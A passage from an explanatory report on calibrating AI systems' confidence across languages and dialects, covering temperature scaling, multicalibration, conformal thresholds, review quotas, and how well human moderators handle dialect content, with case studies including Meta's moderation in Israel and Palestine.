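| Temperature from English | None | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.118 |
| Temperature for each language | 2,500 examples | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Temperature from English, with label smoothing | None | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.094 |
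| Temperature for each language, with label smoothing | 2,500 examples | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.046 |

Swahili had the highest calibration error before correction. Fitting a temperature on English data alone halved the average error in the other languages. Using data from each language reduced that average only slightly more, but combining it with label smoothing halved the error in the worst language. Ahuja and colleagues also found that about 500 examples per language were enough for a low calibration error on XNLI, which is plausible because the temperature is the only number to estimate.

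Calibration error was higher in languages with less pretraining text (correlation −0.80 on XNLI) and in languages whose grammar is less like English (−0.88). Most dialects have little text but a grammar close to the standard variety's, so the first correlation would predict higher calibration error for them and the second would predict lower error.

Using a separate temperature for each language didn't always fix the calibration. On a second task, about causes and effects, the researchers had only 100 examples per language, and separate temperatures left an ECE of 0.16, the same as the English temperature. On XNLI, mBERT had an ECE of 0.45 in Thai, and a temperature for Thai lowered it only to 0.30.

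*On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in five models that answered questions about a passage. ECE averaged 0.07 in English and about 0.18 in 11 other languages. For mBERT, a single temperature fitted on 3,000 examples in seven languages cut the average ECE from 0.164 to 0.059, slightly better than a temperature fitted on 10,600 English examples. ECE in English rose slightly, from 0.068 to 0.079. The multilingual temperature also helped in languages missing from the sample, such as Swahili and Korean. That is encouraging for dialects without labelled data, provided the system is overconfident in all of them.

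Using one temperature for several languages can fail when a model is underconfident in some and overconfident in others. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's average confidence in Japanese was 24% and its accuracy was 43%, while in Yoruba its confidence was 29% and its accuracy was 27%. One temperature can't raise confidence in Japanese and lower it in Yoruba, and applying one to all 15 languages raised the average ECE from 0.224 to 0.234. The method worked much better for Aya, which was overconfident in every language, and reduced its ECE from 0.244 to 0.154. A team should therefore check whether a model is overconfident or underconfident in each variety before sharing a temperature between them.

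### Medical questions in Arabic and English

A recent study of medical exam questions shows that a low calibration error can be of little use. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and a version of Jais adapted to Arabic. She used 4,927 questions in Arabic and 2,816 in English, and fitted a separate temperature for each model and language.

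The last column of the table, calculated from the published error rates, is the share of errors that reviewers would see if they checked the least confident 80% of answers. If they checked a random 80% instead, they would see 80% of the errors.

| Model and language | Accuracy | ECE before → after scaling | AUROC | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.386 → 0.068 | 0.73 | 96% |
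| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.486 → 0.035 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.242 → 0.042 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.309 → 0.042 | 0.58 | 84% |

Qwen in Arabic had the worst calibration before scaling and the best afterwards. Before scaling, it gave more than half of the Arabic questions a confidence above 0.99 and got 48% of those wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, all of these answers would have skipped review. In the half of the test set that Mariya broke down by confidence, no Arabic answer had a confidence above 0.8 after scaling. The same threshold would therefore have let no Arabic errors through, but only because it would have sent every answer to reviewers. In English, 12% of the scaled answers would still have skipped review, and 92% of those were right.

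Jais in Arabic is close to case C, where every answer has the same well-calibrated confidence. After scaling, 98% of its answers had a confidence of around 0.27 or 0.33. These values were accurate but hardly helped to find the errors.

The Arabic and English questions come from different exams, with different subjects and numbers of options. Mariya therefore doesn't attribute the differences between the languages to language itself.

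### Multicalibration

To change the ranking within a variety, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, recommends averaging several models or using a correction that depends on the input as well as its score.

One such correction, multicalibration, aims to calibrate scores within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. For example, a very short request in Moroccan Arabic about a bank card belongs to a language group, a topic group and a length group, and the scores should be accurate for each.

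Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, define it as follows. For a group *g*, take the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, square it, and average over the group's answers. Call the result K(*g*). The scores are approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

K(*g*) ≤ α / μ(*g*)

where α is a tolerance that the developer chooses and μ(*g*) is the group's share of all the data.

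The algorithm repeats one kind of correction:

1. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, compare confidence with accuracy.
2. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the combination's share of all the data, is largest.
3. Replace the confidence of those answers with their observed accuracy.
4. Start again, because the correction may have changed other groups, and stop when every group is within the limit.

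Suppose 2% of all answers are dialect answers with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%. Correcting their confidence reduces the mean squared error by 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. Correcting a gap of five percentage points that affects 40% of the data reduces it by 0.001, so the algorithm does that first. The limit α also allows larger gaps in small groups. If α is 0.0001, the typical gap can be at most one percentage point over the whole dataset, but up to ten percentage points in a dialect that makes up 1% of the data. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the varieties where it is most needed, unless the developer collects extra dialect data or sets a much smaller α.

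Unlike a separate temperature, multicalibration can improve the ranking of answers within a variety, because the other groups divide the variety's answers. For example, Fedorova and colleagues first calibrated the scores of a language model, Qwen3-8B, by topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, calibration looked good, with an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. Adding groups based on such features of the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions. For a dialect, a developer could try groups based on grammatical features that often cause errors, such as a missing "is".

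All this takes much more data than fitting a temperature. With ten confidence levels and 50 labelled answers at each, every group needs 500 examples, and the observed accuracy at each level still has a margin of error of about 12 points. Correcting scores to match such noisy figures can make the scores worse. *MCGrad* (2025) lists this kind of overfitting as one reason developers avoid multicalibration, along with the resources needed to handle many groups. The paper's method, designed for very large datasets, lowered ECE in 86% of more than 120 models on a company's internal platform.

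Developers also have to decide which groups to list, which is difficult when dialect labels are missing or wrong. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which covers language models that judge which of two responses is better, avoids this by looking for groups in a model's internal representation of the text. Listing the known groups as well can reduce the remaining error. A similar method might find dialect text without labels, but only if the representation separates it from the standard variety.

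### Confidence from a model's inner layers

Zhou and colleagues improved LLaMA3's ranking by reading its confidence from layers before the last one. The next table compares versions of this method on exam questions in 15 languages. Isotonic regression recalibrates the scores by fitting a rising step function to them.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
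| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Same set of layers for all languages | 0.118 | 0.74 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| Layers chosen for each language, with isotonic regression | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

Choosing layers separately for each language improved calibration but not ranking. For an escalation rule, using the same layers for all languages may be good enough, and it doesn't require knowing which language a request is in. Isotonic regression improved calibration further but made ranking worse, because it gives the same confidence to all answers on the same step, so the rule can no longer rank them.

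Ranking improved even more for a LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, whose AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79. But on a reading test, Aya's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.70. The researchers chose layers for good calibration, which doesn't guarantee good ranking.

In use, the method adds almost no computation, because the model already calculates every layer to produce its answer. To choose the layers, Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 labelled examples per language. With 500, the method chose nearly the same layers, but with 100 the overlap was only about half. The language labels don't need to be very accurate, since replacing 20% of them with the wrong language raised ECE by less than one percentage point.

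Choosing layers for each variety can worsen calibration in the standard one. On mathematics problems where LLaMA3 wrote out its reasoning, choosing layers for each language reduced the average ECE from 0.35 to 0.19 but raised it in English from 0.15 to 0.18. An operator could avoid this by keeping the last layer for English. The study compared languages, so it is still unknown whether a dialect needs different layers from its standard variety. In the 70-billion-parameter model, related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese shared most of their best layers, which suggests that a dialect could often use those of its standard variety.

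### Training on the variety

More training can reduce errors as well as improve calibration. On XNLI, Ahuja and colleagues continued training XLM-R on 2,500 examples in each language. Its average accuracy outside English rose from 74.9% to 79.4%, and its ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.077. Further training also fixed mBERT's calibration in the languages where temperature scaling had failed, lowering its highest ECE in any language to 0.043. But on the cause-and-effect task, XLM-R's accuracy dropped from 74.3% to 67.2% after training on only 100 examples per language. The researchers recommend more training only if there is enough data, and otherwise a separate temperature with label smoothing.

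Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original model unchanged. One model can then have an adapter for each dialect without risking its performance in the standard variety, as long as the system selects the right adapter. Adapters take less computation to train and less storage than a separate model for each dialect, but training them still requires dialect text.

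Fadli and colleagues' results give an idea of how many labels a separate model for each language needs. They trained small classifiers on up to 500 labelled sentences in each of ten Indonesian regional languages and compared them with the decision model Jev, which had no such training. In nine of the languages, a simple classifier based on word counts did not reliably match Jev even with 500 labels. In Buginese, where Jev's F1 score was only 0.51, 25 labels were enough, and with 500 the classifier reached 0.76. Training a small model is therefore most useful for the few varieties where the main system does very badly.

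Most of the expense is paying speakers to label sentences. Computing was a minor cost, since the study's 1,270 training runs took about 24 hours on graphics processors, or just over a minute each. The main results for these trained models are F1 scores, which show that the models made fewer errors but not whether the remaining errors have low confidence.

Machine translation can produce training data more cheaply. Yang and colleagues trained mBERT on 9,929 English questions and then added translations into five languages, which reduced average ECE from 0.178 to 0.056. Adding the same number of new English questions instead reduced it only to 0.122, although this improved English calibration more. The translations helped another model, mT5, much less, reducing its average ECE from 0.241 to 0.224. This option is available only for dialects that software can translate into.

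For a language model, putting examples in the prompt may be enough. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 two examples in the language of the question, accuracy and calibration generally improved, and examples similar to the question worked better than random ones. This method still requires a stock of labelled examples in the dialect and makes every request longer.

### Using a stronger model

A better model can reduce errors without any dialect data. On samples of the Indonesian test sets, Claude Opus 5.5 was 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points more accurate than Jev. On the NusaX sentiment sentences, the larger Claude and GPT models had an AURC of 0.021 to 0.033, compared with 0.066 for Jev, partly because they made fewer errors. These larger models stated their confidence as a number, so stated confidence can work well as a signal in a strong model.

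The two larger Claude models cost about 350 to 620 times as much per decision as Jev and took several seconds instead of 0.4. At around $10 per 1,000 decisions, they may still be much cheaper than human review. But these scores are averages over all the language versions, so an operator would need to check that results for the weakest variety also improve.

### Feedback in several languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models comment on their own proposed answers in several related languages, then decide whether to abstain. They reported better decisions about when to abstain than with existing methods, including in languages with little data. An escalation rule could send the questions that models decline to answer to a reviewer.

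This method needs no access to the model's layers or probabilities, but each request requires several additional responses. For a dialect, it would be natural to use feedback in the standard variety, where the model is strongest. That could reveal gaps in the model's knowledge, but it is less likely to help if the model has already misread a dialect word, because all the comments may then be based on the same misreading.

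### Translating the input into the standard variety

Translating each request into the standard variety could solve the problem if the system works well in that variety. Fadli and colleagues tested how much this could help by giving Jev the Indonesian version of each regional sentence. Accuracy rose in every language, by 0.5 to 37.2 percentage points on NusaX, with the largest gain in Buginese. On a second sentiment test, it rose by only about two points in Betawi, Javanese, Minangkabau and Sundanese. These gains are an upper limit because the Indonesian sentences were the originals, which people had translated into the regional languages.

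Machine translation did much worse. The researchers translated the regional sentences into Indonesian with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model that supported only seven of the ten NusaX regional languages. Across all the test sets, Jev's accuracy fell in 6 of 13 language versions. In Buginese it rose by 11.7 points, even though translation quality was lowest there. Translation mostly introduced mistakes in languages Jev already handled well, but even a poor translation helped when Jev could process very little of the original language.

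Grimbly's gains from translating African languages into English fit this explanation, because his models were close to guessing in many of those languages. Most dialects are probably more like Javanese than Buginese in this respect, since a system that works well in the standard variety usually understands much of the dialect. An operator should therefore test translation on each variety and use it only where it helps.

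Translation could also make errors harder to catch. If the translator misreads a dialect word, it may still produce a fluent standard sentence with the wrong meaning. Translation also removes the unusual spelling or grammar that might have lowered the system's confidence, so the system could answer the wrong question with high confidence. To find out how often this happens, a team can compare the capture rate with and without translation on the same dialect requests, and give reviewers the original text alongside the translation.

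## Setting thresholds and review quotas when varieties differ

Reviewers' time is limited, so an operator has to decide how to divide it between varieties. The main options are one shared threshold, equal review quotas, separate thresholds chosen to equalize the varieties' residual error rates, and random audits of confident answers.

In case B of the earlier example, the system makes 100 errors on 1,000 standard requests and 250 on 1,000 dialect requests. A shared threshold of 0.8 sends 150 answers in each variety to reviewers, so equal quotas would change nothing. Reviewers found errors in 40% of the dialect answers they checked. The next table compares this even split with other ways of using reviewers, assuming that further dialect reviews would find errors at the same rate. That is optimistic, because an escalation rule normally starts with the answers most likely to be wrong.

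| Policy | Standard reviews | Dialect reviews | Standard residual error rate | Dialect residual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared threshold of 0.8, or equal quotas | 150 | 150 | 3.5% | 22.4% |
| All 300 reviews go to the dialect | 0 | 300 | 10% | 18.6% |
| Separate thresholds, both aiming at 10% | 0 | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Separate thresholds, both aiming at 3.5% | 150 | about 590 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
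| Shared threshold, plus 50 random audits in each variety | 200 | 200 | 3.5% | 22.4% |

However they are divided, 300 reviews are too few to make the two residual error rates equal. Even if all 300 went to the dialect, its rate would still be almost twice as high as the standard variety's. The operator would have to hire more reviewers, improve the system or stop automating some dialect requests. A better confidence signal would also help. In case A, where low confidence identifies errors more reliably, 400 dialect reviews were enough to reach 10%.

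An operator might instead want to correct as many errors as possible overall. If reviewers correct every error they see, accuracy after review is the system's own accuracy plus the share of answers reviewed times the review yield, as Kivlichan and colleagues show. In case B, this gives 97% for the standard variety and 81% for the dialect. The operator corrects more errors by moving reviews to the variety where the next review is more likely to find one. A shared threshold does this if confidence is equally well calibrated in both varieties. If the system is overconfident in the dialect, a dialect answer with a confidence of 0.85 may be wrong more often than a standard answer with 0.75, but a shared threshold between those values sends only the standard answer to a reviewer.

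### When confidence does not rank the errors

Suppose confidence contains no information about which dialect answers are wrong. Reviewing *n* of the 1,000 answers then catches the same share of the errors as of the answers, and the residual error rate is

250 × (1 − *n*/1,000) / (1,000 − *n*) = 25%

for any *n* below 1,000. No threshold can lower it. Reviewing 400 answers would still correct about 100 errors, but the remaining 600 answers would be no more reliable than before. Random audits leave the rates in the table unchanged for the same reason.

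Yao and colleagues tested gpt-6-luna on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It got 36% of the Urdu items wrong, and escalating the least confident half would have lowered the residual error rate only to 29%. In English, the same policy would have lowered it from 18% to 8%. No threshold brought the residual rate down to 5% in any of the 15 languages tested.

### Equal quotas in four languages

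Hossen and colleagues compared a shared ranking with equal quotas, but they escalated questions to a larger model rather than to people. In each of three model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered every question, and one with 3 to 4 billion answered the escalated questions again. The questions were the same in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and covered reading comprehension, exam-style knowledge and reasoning, and naming the topic of a text. The researchers measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

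The researchers tested two ways of escalating half of the questions. The shared ranking escalated the least confident half across all four languages, while equal quotas escalated the least confident half within each language. Under the shared ranking, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points across the nine combinations of model family and task. The largest gap was for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the ranking escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones.

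| Language | Average share escalated, shared ranking | Combinations in which it was escalated least | Accuracy, shared ranking | Accuracy, equal quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 43.98% | 5 of 9 | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.04% | 3 of 9 | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.85% | 0 of 9 | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.14% | 1 of 9 | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English had the lowest escalation rate on average, but languages with more training data did not always have lower rates than those with less. Bangla, for example, had the lowest rate in three combinations.

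Equal quotas had little effect on total accuracy. In seven of the nine combinations, it was not clearly different from accuracy under the shared ranking. With Qwen3, the shared ranking was 0.69 points better on reading comprehension and 0.38 points worse on exam questions. But equal quotas moved escalations towards English, which already had the highest accuracy, and the average gap between English and Urdu grew from about 13 to 15 points.

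A low escalation rate can be appropriate or harmful. The small Qwen3 model was right on 72% of the English reading questions and only 39% to 43% of the others, so fewer English questions needed escalation. On exam questions, the small Llama model was right on only 14% of questions in both English and Bangla. The larger Llama model would have raised accuracy by 19 points in English and 5 in Bangla. Yet the shared ranking escalated only 45% of the English questions, compared with 55% of the Bangla ones.

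The task affected how well low confidence identified errors that the larger model could correct. The average AUROC was 0.71 for topics, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.51 for exam questions. Changing the quotas can't fix the weak ranking on exam questions, where escalating the least confident half was no better than escalating a random half for two of the three families. Escalating the best possible half of the exam questions would have given 33% to 36% accuracy, compared with 20% to 25% when using confidence.

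The best way to divide escalations between languages could be different with human reviewers. Both models were wrong on about two thirds of the exam questions, so escalating those questions gained nothing, whereas a knowledgeable person might have corrected many of them. The time escalation takes would also be different. Escalating half of the questions took only 3% less time for Qwen3, and 1% less for Llama, than sending every question to the larger model.

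### Separate thresholds in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. With a threshold of 0.9 for all languages, every model handled more requests without review in English than in any other language. Differences in accuracy explain only part of this gap. When the researchers recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers in every language were right, coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points above the average.

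They then gave each language its own threshold. They used half of the requests to find the lowest threshold that kept the residual error rate within 5%, and applied it to the other half. They repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Model | Coverage in English | Average coverage in the other languages | Lowest coverage | Share of thresholds that exceeded 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-6-luna | 57.8% | 40.5% | 9.8% (Javanese) | 48.9% |
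| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 29.4% (Burmese) | 52.7% |
| Perplexity Decider | 86.7% | 67.8% | 39.6% (Khmer) | 51.2% |

Separate thresholds therefore make error rates more equal but waiting unequal. With gpt-6-luna, reviewers would have to handle nine out of ten Javanese requests. The average residual error rate was close to the 5% target, at 5.1% to 5.2%, but about half of the individual thresholds produced error rates above 5%. This is expected when thresholds only just meet the limit on the first half of the data, so an operator who needs the limit to hold has to leave a safety margin.

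A small sample can also produce a badly wrong threshold. In a run with 150 other requests, a threshold of 0.52 seemed high enough to keep gpt-6-luna's English errors within 5%. On the 1,000 requests in the main test, even a threshold of 0.9 left errors at 5.1%.

Translating the requests into English with a language model reduced the unevenness. Among requests that a model answered correctly in both languages, the average gap in coverage at a threshold of 0.9 fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. With separate thresholds, English's lead was still 6.7–13.7 points after translation. These requests were originally written in English, which could make them easier to translate back. But translation also helped with requests that speakers of five African languages had written themselves, raising gpt-6-luna's coverage from 60% to 78%. Higher coverage can come with more errors, though, and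 in Swahili gpt-6-luna's residual error rate on the main requests rose from 5.8% to 7.1%.

### Conformal risk control by group

Conformal risk control is a way to build in a safety margin, and it comes with a statistical guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply it to groups of requests. The basic procedure for one group is:

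1. Choose the highest acceptable residual error rate, such as 10%, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, such as 5%.
2. Collect labelled answers from the group. For each possible threshold, count the answers that would skip review and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for chance.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose upper bound is acceptable. If there isn't one, escalate every answer in the group.

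If 100 answers would skip review and 3 of them are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7.6%. The threshold therefore meets a limit of 10% but fails a limit of 5%, even though the observed error rate is 3%. To make the guarantee hold for several groups at once, Salem and colleagues divide the acceptable probability of failure by the number of groups.

This makes the guarantee hard to meet for rare varieties. With a limit of 5%, a single variety needs at least 59 labelled answers that would skip review, all of them correct. If the guarantee has to cover 50 varieties at once, each needs at least 135. At 30% coverage, a team would have to label about 450 requests per variety to get 135 such answers, and more if any were wrong.

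Salem and colleagues reduce this problem by arranging groups in a hierarchy. An answer that fails its own group's threshold, or whose group has too few labels, can still pass the threshold of a broader group. They set the broader threshold using only answers that had not passed a narrower group's threshold, because those answers are usually harder.

On 1,172 school science questions with a limit of 10%, this method never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48%. The single threshold exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, when it should have done so in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small labelled sample, but choosing the most permissive of 100 possible thresholds on the same data may also have contributed.

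Separate thresholds were most useful when the mix of requests changed. The researchers set thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With Qwen3-4B, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of trials after this change, while separate thresholds never exceeded it. A shared threshold could fail in the same way if the proportion of dialect requests grew after launch.

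However, much of the improvement came from escalating more questions. When the researchers made the single threshold strict enough to match the hierarchical method's coverage, it protected the worst group about as well in five of six comparisons. This result may not hold for dialects, because the groups in this test were levels of difficulty that the researchers had defined by the model's own confidence. A stricter threshold therefore automatically excludes most of the "hard" questions. If a system is overconfident in a dialect, many dialect errors will still pass the stricter threshold.

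Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a related method on news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa, which they sorted with a simple classifier based on words and short character sequences. For each article, the method lists every label whose probability is above a cutoff, and the system acts alone only if the list has exactly one label. The list should contain the right label at least 90% of the time, so at most 10% of all articles should get a wrong label without review.

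With one cutoff for all languages, the lists contained the right label 90% of the time overall but only 77.5% of the time in Somali. The system sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person and got 20.5% of the rest wrong. With a separate cutoff for Somali, it sent 42.9% to a person and got 5.6% of the rest wrong. For every 1,000 Somali articles, reviewers would therefore read about 334 more and prevent about 154 errors.

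The shared cutoff failed most clearly on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages missing from the training data for that task. The system labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets without review. Its accuracy on these was 34% and 38%, hardly better than guessing among the three possible labels. Separate cutoffs sent at least 95% of the tweets in those languages to a person, so the system labelled almost none on its own.

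Vangala and Navya say 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. Yao and colleagues found that 300 labels per language guaranteed a usable threshold in only 63% of cases for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. The two guarantees differ. Vangala and Navya limit wrong answers to 10% of all requests, on average over many labelled samples. Yao and colleagues required 90% confidence that at most 5% of the unreviewed answers were wrong, and they also corrected for trying 50 thresholds.

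Both kinds of guarantee require correct labels and labelled requests that resemble future ones. Vangala and Navya found that the second condition failed for two Arabic dialects. When they set the cutoffs on one official part of the tweet dataset and tested them on another, the lists contained the right label only 80% of the time in Moroccan Arabic and 85% in Algerian Arabic. When they mixed the two parts at random, both figures rose to 90%. Changing the system can also make a guarantee fail. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the old threshold left an error rate of 20%, twice the limit.

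Random labelling mistakes mostly make the method more cautious. When Salem and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels, coverage with a single threshold dropped from 85% to 57%, and the residual error rate also fell. Systematic mistakes could be more dangerous, because if annotators share the system's misreading of a dialect, they will mark its errors as correct, and the guarantee will apply to an error rate that leaves those errors out.

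### Random audits of confident answers

In a random audit, reviewers check some of the answers that the rule let through, whatever their confidence. In case B, an audit of 50 such answers per variety would find about 11 errors in the dialect and 2 in the standard variety. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so an audit of this size would be enough to detect a gap of 19 points, which the review yield gives little sign of.

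Audits can also find errors that practical thresholds miss. In the disinformation test by Lucas and colleagues, for example, dialect conversion caused errors with a confidence above 0.95. In case B, an audited dialect answer has a 22% chance of being wrong. If the standard answers just below the threshold are wrong less often than that, the operator would correct more errors by moving some reviews from those answers to dialect audits.

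The audited answers also provide recent labels for setting separate thresholds. The operator has to give them more weight when combining them with escalated answers. If reviewers audit 50 of the 850 answers that were not escalated, each audited answer represents 17.

A random sample may include very few dialect answers. If 2% of unreviewed answers are in a dialect, an audit of 1,000 will contain only about 20. The operator then needs to sample dialect answers more heavily, which requires some way to identify them. The dialect labels can be approximate, because reviewers who know the dialect can correct them before anyone calculates an error rate.

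### Using the variety at run time

To use separate thresholds or equal quotas, the system must identify the language variety of each request before deciding whether to escalate it. The main argument for using this information is that a shared threshold, which ignores variety, can still have very unequal effects, as it did in Somali.

One objection is that the system will often misidentify the variety. Vangala and Navya point out that language identification is less reliable for languages with little data. Many short texts are also valid in several dialects. Suppose a separate threshold in case B would lower the dialect's residual error rate to 10%, but the system mistakes 40% of dialect requests for the standard variety. If those requests are otherwise typical, the dialect's overall rate would be about 17%. The benefit would also go mainly to people whose writing has the most obvious dialect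 features.

Dialect can also be a proxy for ethnicity. A rule that treats African American English differently will treat many Black users differently, based on a guess about their dialect that they never agreed to. They may get fewer wrong answers but wait longer, and the operator may end up with records that indicate users' ethnicity. Discrimination law in some countries could restrict such a rule even if it is meant to reduce errors.

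A compromise is to use variety labels only for testing. The operator measures the residual error rate in each variety on a labelled sample, then raises the shared threshold until the highest rate is acceptable. The system doesn't need to classify anyone's dialect, but reviewers have to check more answers in the standard variety, and the method fails if no threshold brings the worst variety's error rate down to an acceptable level.

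Group-specific thresholds can also increase mistakes. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta made its automatic filters for hostile comments stricter in the region, and then stricter still only in the Palestinian territories, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner and colleagues, 2023). Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the filters had required 80% confidence that a comment was offensive, and that Meta lowered this to 40% in the region and later to 25% for Palestinians. If the scores were well calibrated, three out of four comments scoring 25% would not have been offensive.

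The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, confirmed that Meta had temporarily lowered the confidence threshold for removing content automatically. The Board's account covers content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, so Meta set these thresholds by place, not by language or dialect. The percentages and the lower threshold for Palestinians alone come from press reports. A Meta spokesperson explained the lower threshold by saying that more Palestinian comments broke the company's rules.

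Lowering this kind of threshold leads to more automatic removals, not more human review. The lower thresholds also made mistaken removals more likely, according to a Board briefing quoted in PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos of Israel-Hamas war*. Meanwhile, Meta was not using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly, according to The Intercept (2023), citing the same Wall Street Journal investigation. Meta had called the lower thresholds temporary, but they were still in place on December 11, 2023.

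## Whether the human reviewer catches the error

Escalation protects dialect speakers only if reviewers do better than the system on the escalated answers. In case A of the earlier example, the rule escalated 190 of the 250 dialect errors and let the other 60 through without review. A reviewer who corrects 90% of the escalated errors leaves 19, so 79 errors remain in total. One who corrects 60% leaves 76, for a total of 136.

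| Per 1,000 requests | Dialect, reviewer corrects 90% | Dialect, reviewer corrects 60% | Standard variety, reviewer corrects 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated errors left | 19 | 76 | 7 |
| Errors never escalated | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Total errors left | 79 | 136 | 37 |
| Share of the system's errors corrected | 68% | 46% | 63% |

The capture rate in case A was slightly higher for the dialect, at 76% against 70% for the standard variety. Reviewers who are worse at correcting errors in the dialect can reverse that advantage. If they correct 90% of the escalated errors in the standard variety, they have to correct at least 83% in the dialect for its speakers to get as large a share of errors fixed.

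Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones, and 210 of the 400 escalated dialect answers were right. Suppose a reviewer decides every case afresh and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the system was right. This reviewer corrects 114 errors and introduces 84, so 400 reviews reduce the total only from 250 errors to 220. A reviewer who is right less than 52.5% of the time, the system's accuracy on the escalated answers, makes the results worse.

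### Posts that reach reviewers who don't know the dialect

The most direct evidence about who reviews dialect text comes from social media moderation. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022), by the consultancy BSR, examined how Meta moderated posts during the violence of May 2021. Meta commissioned the review after a recommendation by the Oversight Board. Adjusted for the number of users, the data indicated that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content.

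BSR named two possible causes for Meta to investigate. The company's Arabic classifiers may make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and Arabic posts "may not have been routed" to reviewers who understand the dialect. BSR did not establish that either had caused the wrongful removals. It thought Hebrew posts were less exposed to the routing problem because Hebrew is more standardised and spoken mainly in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew posts are likely to know both the language and the context.

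Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the classifier. According to BSR, Meta trained its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the classifiers probably reproduce the errors of reviewers who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, covers the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. The automated systems it describes in effect follow an escalation rule. Moderators at TikTok and Meta told Elswah that they received posts from any Arab country, whatever dialect they themselves spoke, and that this often led to errors. One moderator blamed most mistakes on moderators not understanding the language. A single word can mislead a reader from a neighbouring country. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

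Moderators have little time to look up such a word. One at TikTok had to review about 170 videos a day and decide on each within 20 seconds to a minute. Applicants take a test on Arabic dialects during their training, but moderators told the same organisation for a later report that their dialect test was easy to pass.

That later report, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), compares Maghrebi Arabic with Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. It found that moderators generally have to review dialects other than their own, which causes many errors. For Quechua, a representative of one social media company said that the company sometimes machine-translated posts into Spanish for review. A reviewer who sees only the Spanish cannot tell whether the Quechua was mistranslated. The report also describes an exception, the Tanzanian platform JamiiForums, which relies mainly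 on human moderators and assigns them content in their native language. JamiiForums has about three million users, so its approach may not work for a much larger platform.

These reports show that companies sent posts to people who did not know the dialect, but not how many errors resulted. Elswah interviewed only six moderators for the Maghrebi study. Neither she nor BSR gives reviewers' accuracy by dialect, so the 60% in the table above is only an illustration.

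BSR had recommended that Meta keep working on ways to route Arabic posts by dialect or region. Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect of a post and gives priority to the moderators most likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors but has published no accuracy figures. Keleg and Magdy found software that identifies dialects to be unreliable, but some of its mistakes are harmless for routing, because a speaker of any dialect in which a sentence is valid can usually review it.

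### Queues full of similar cases

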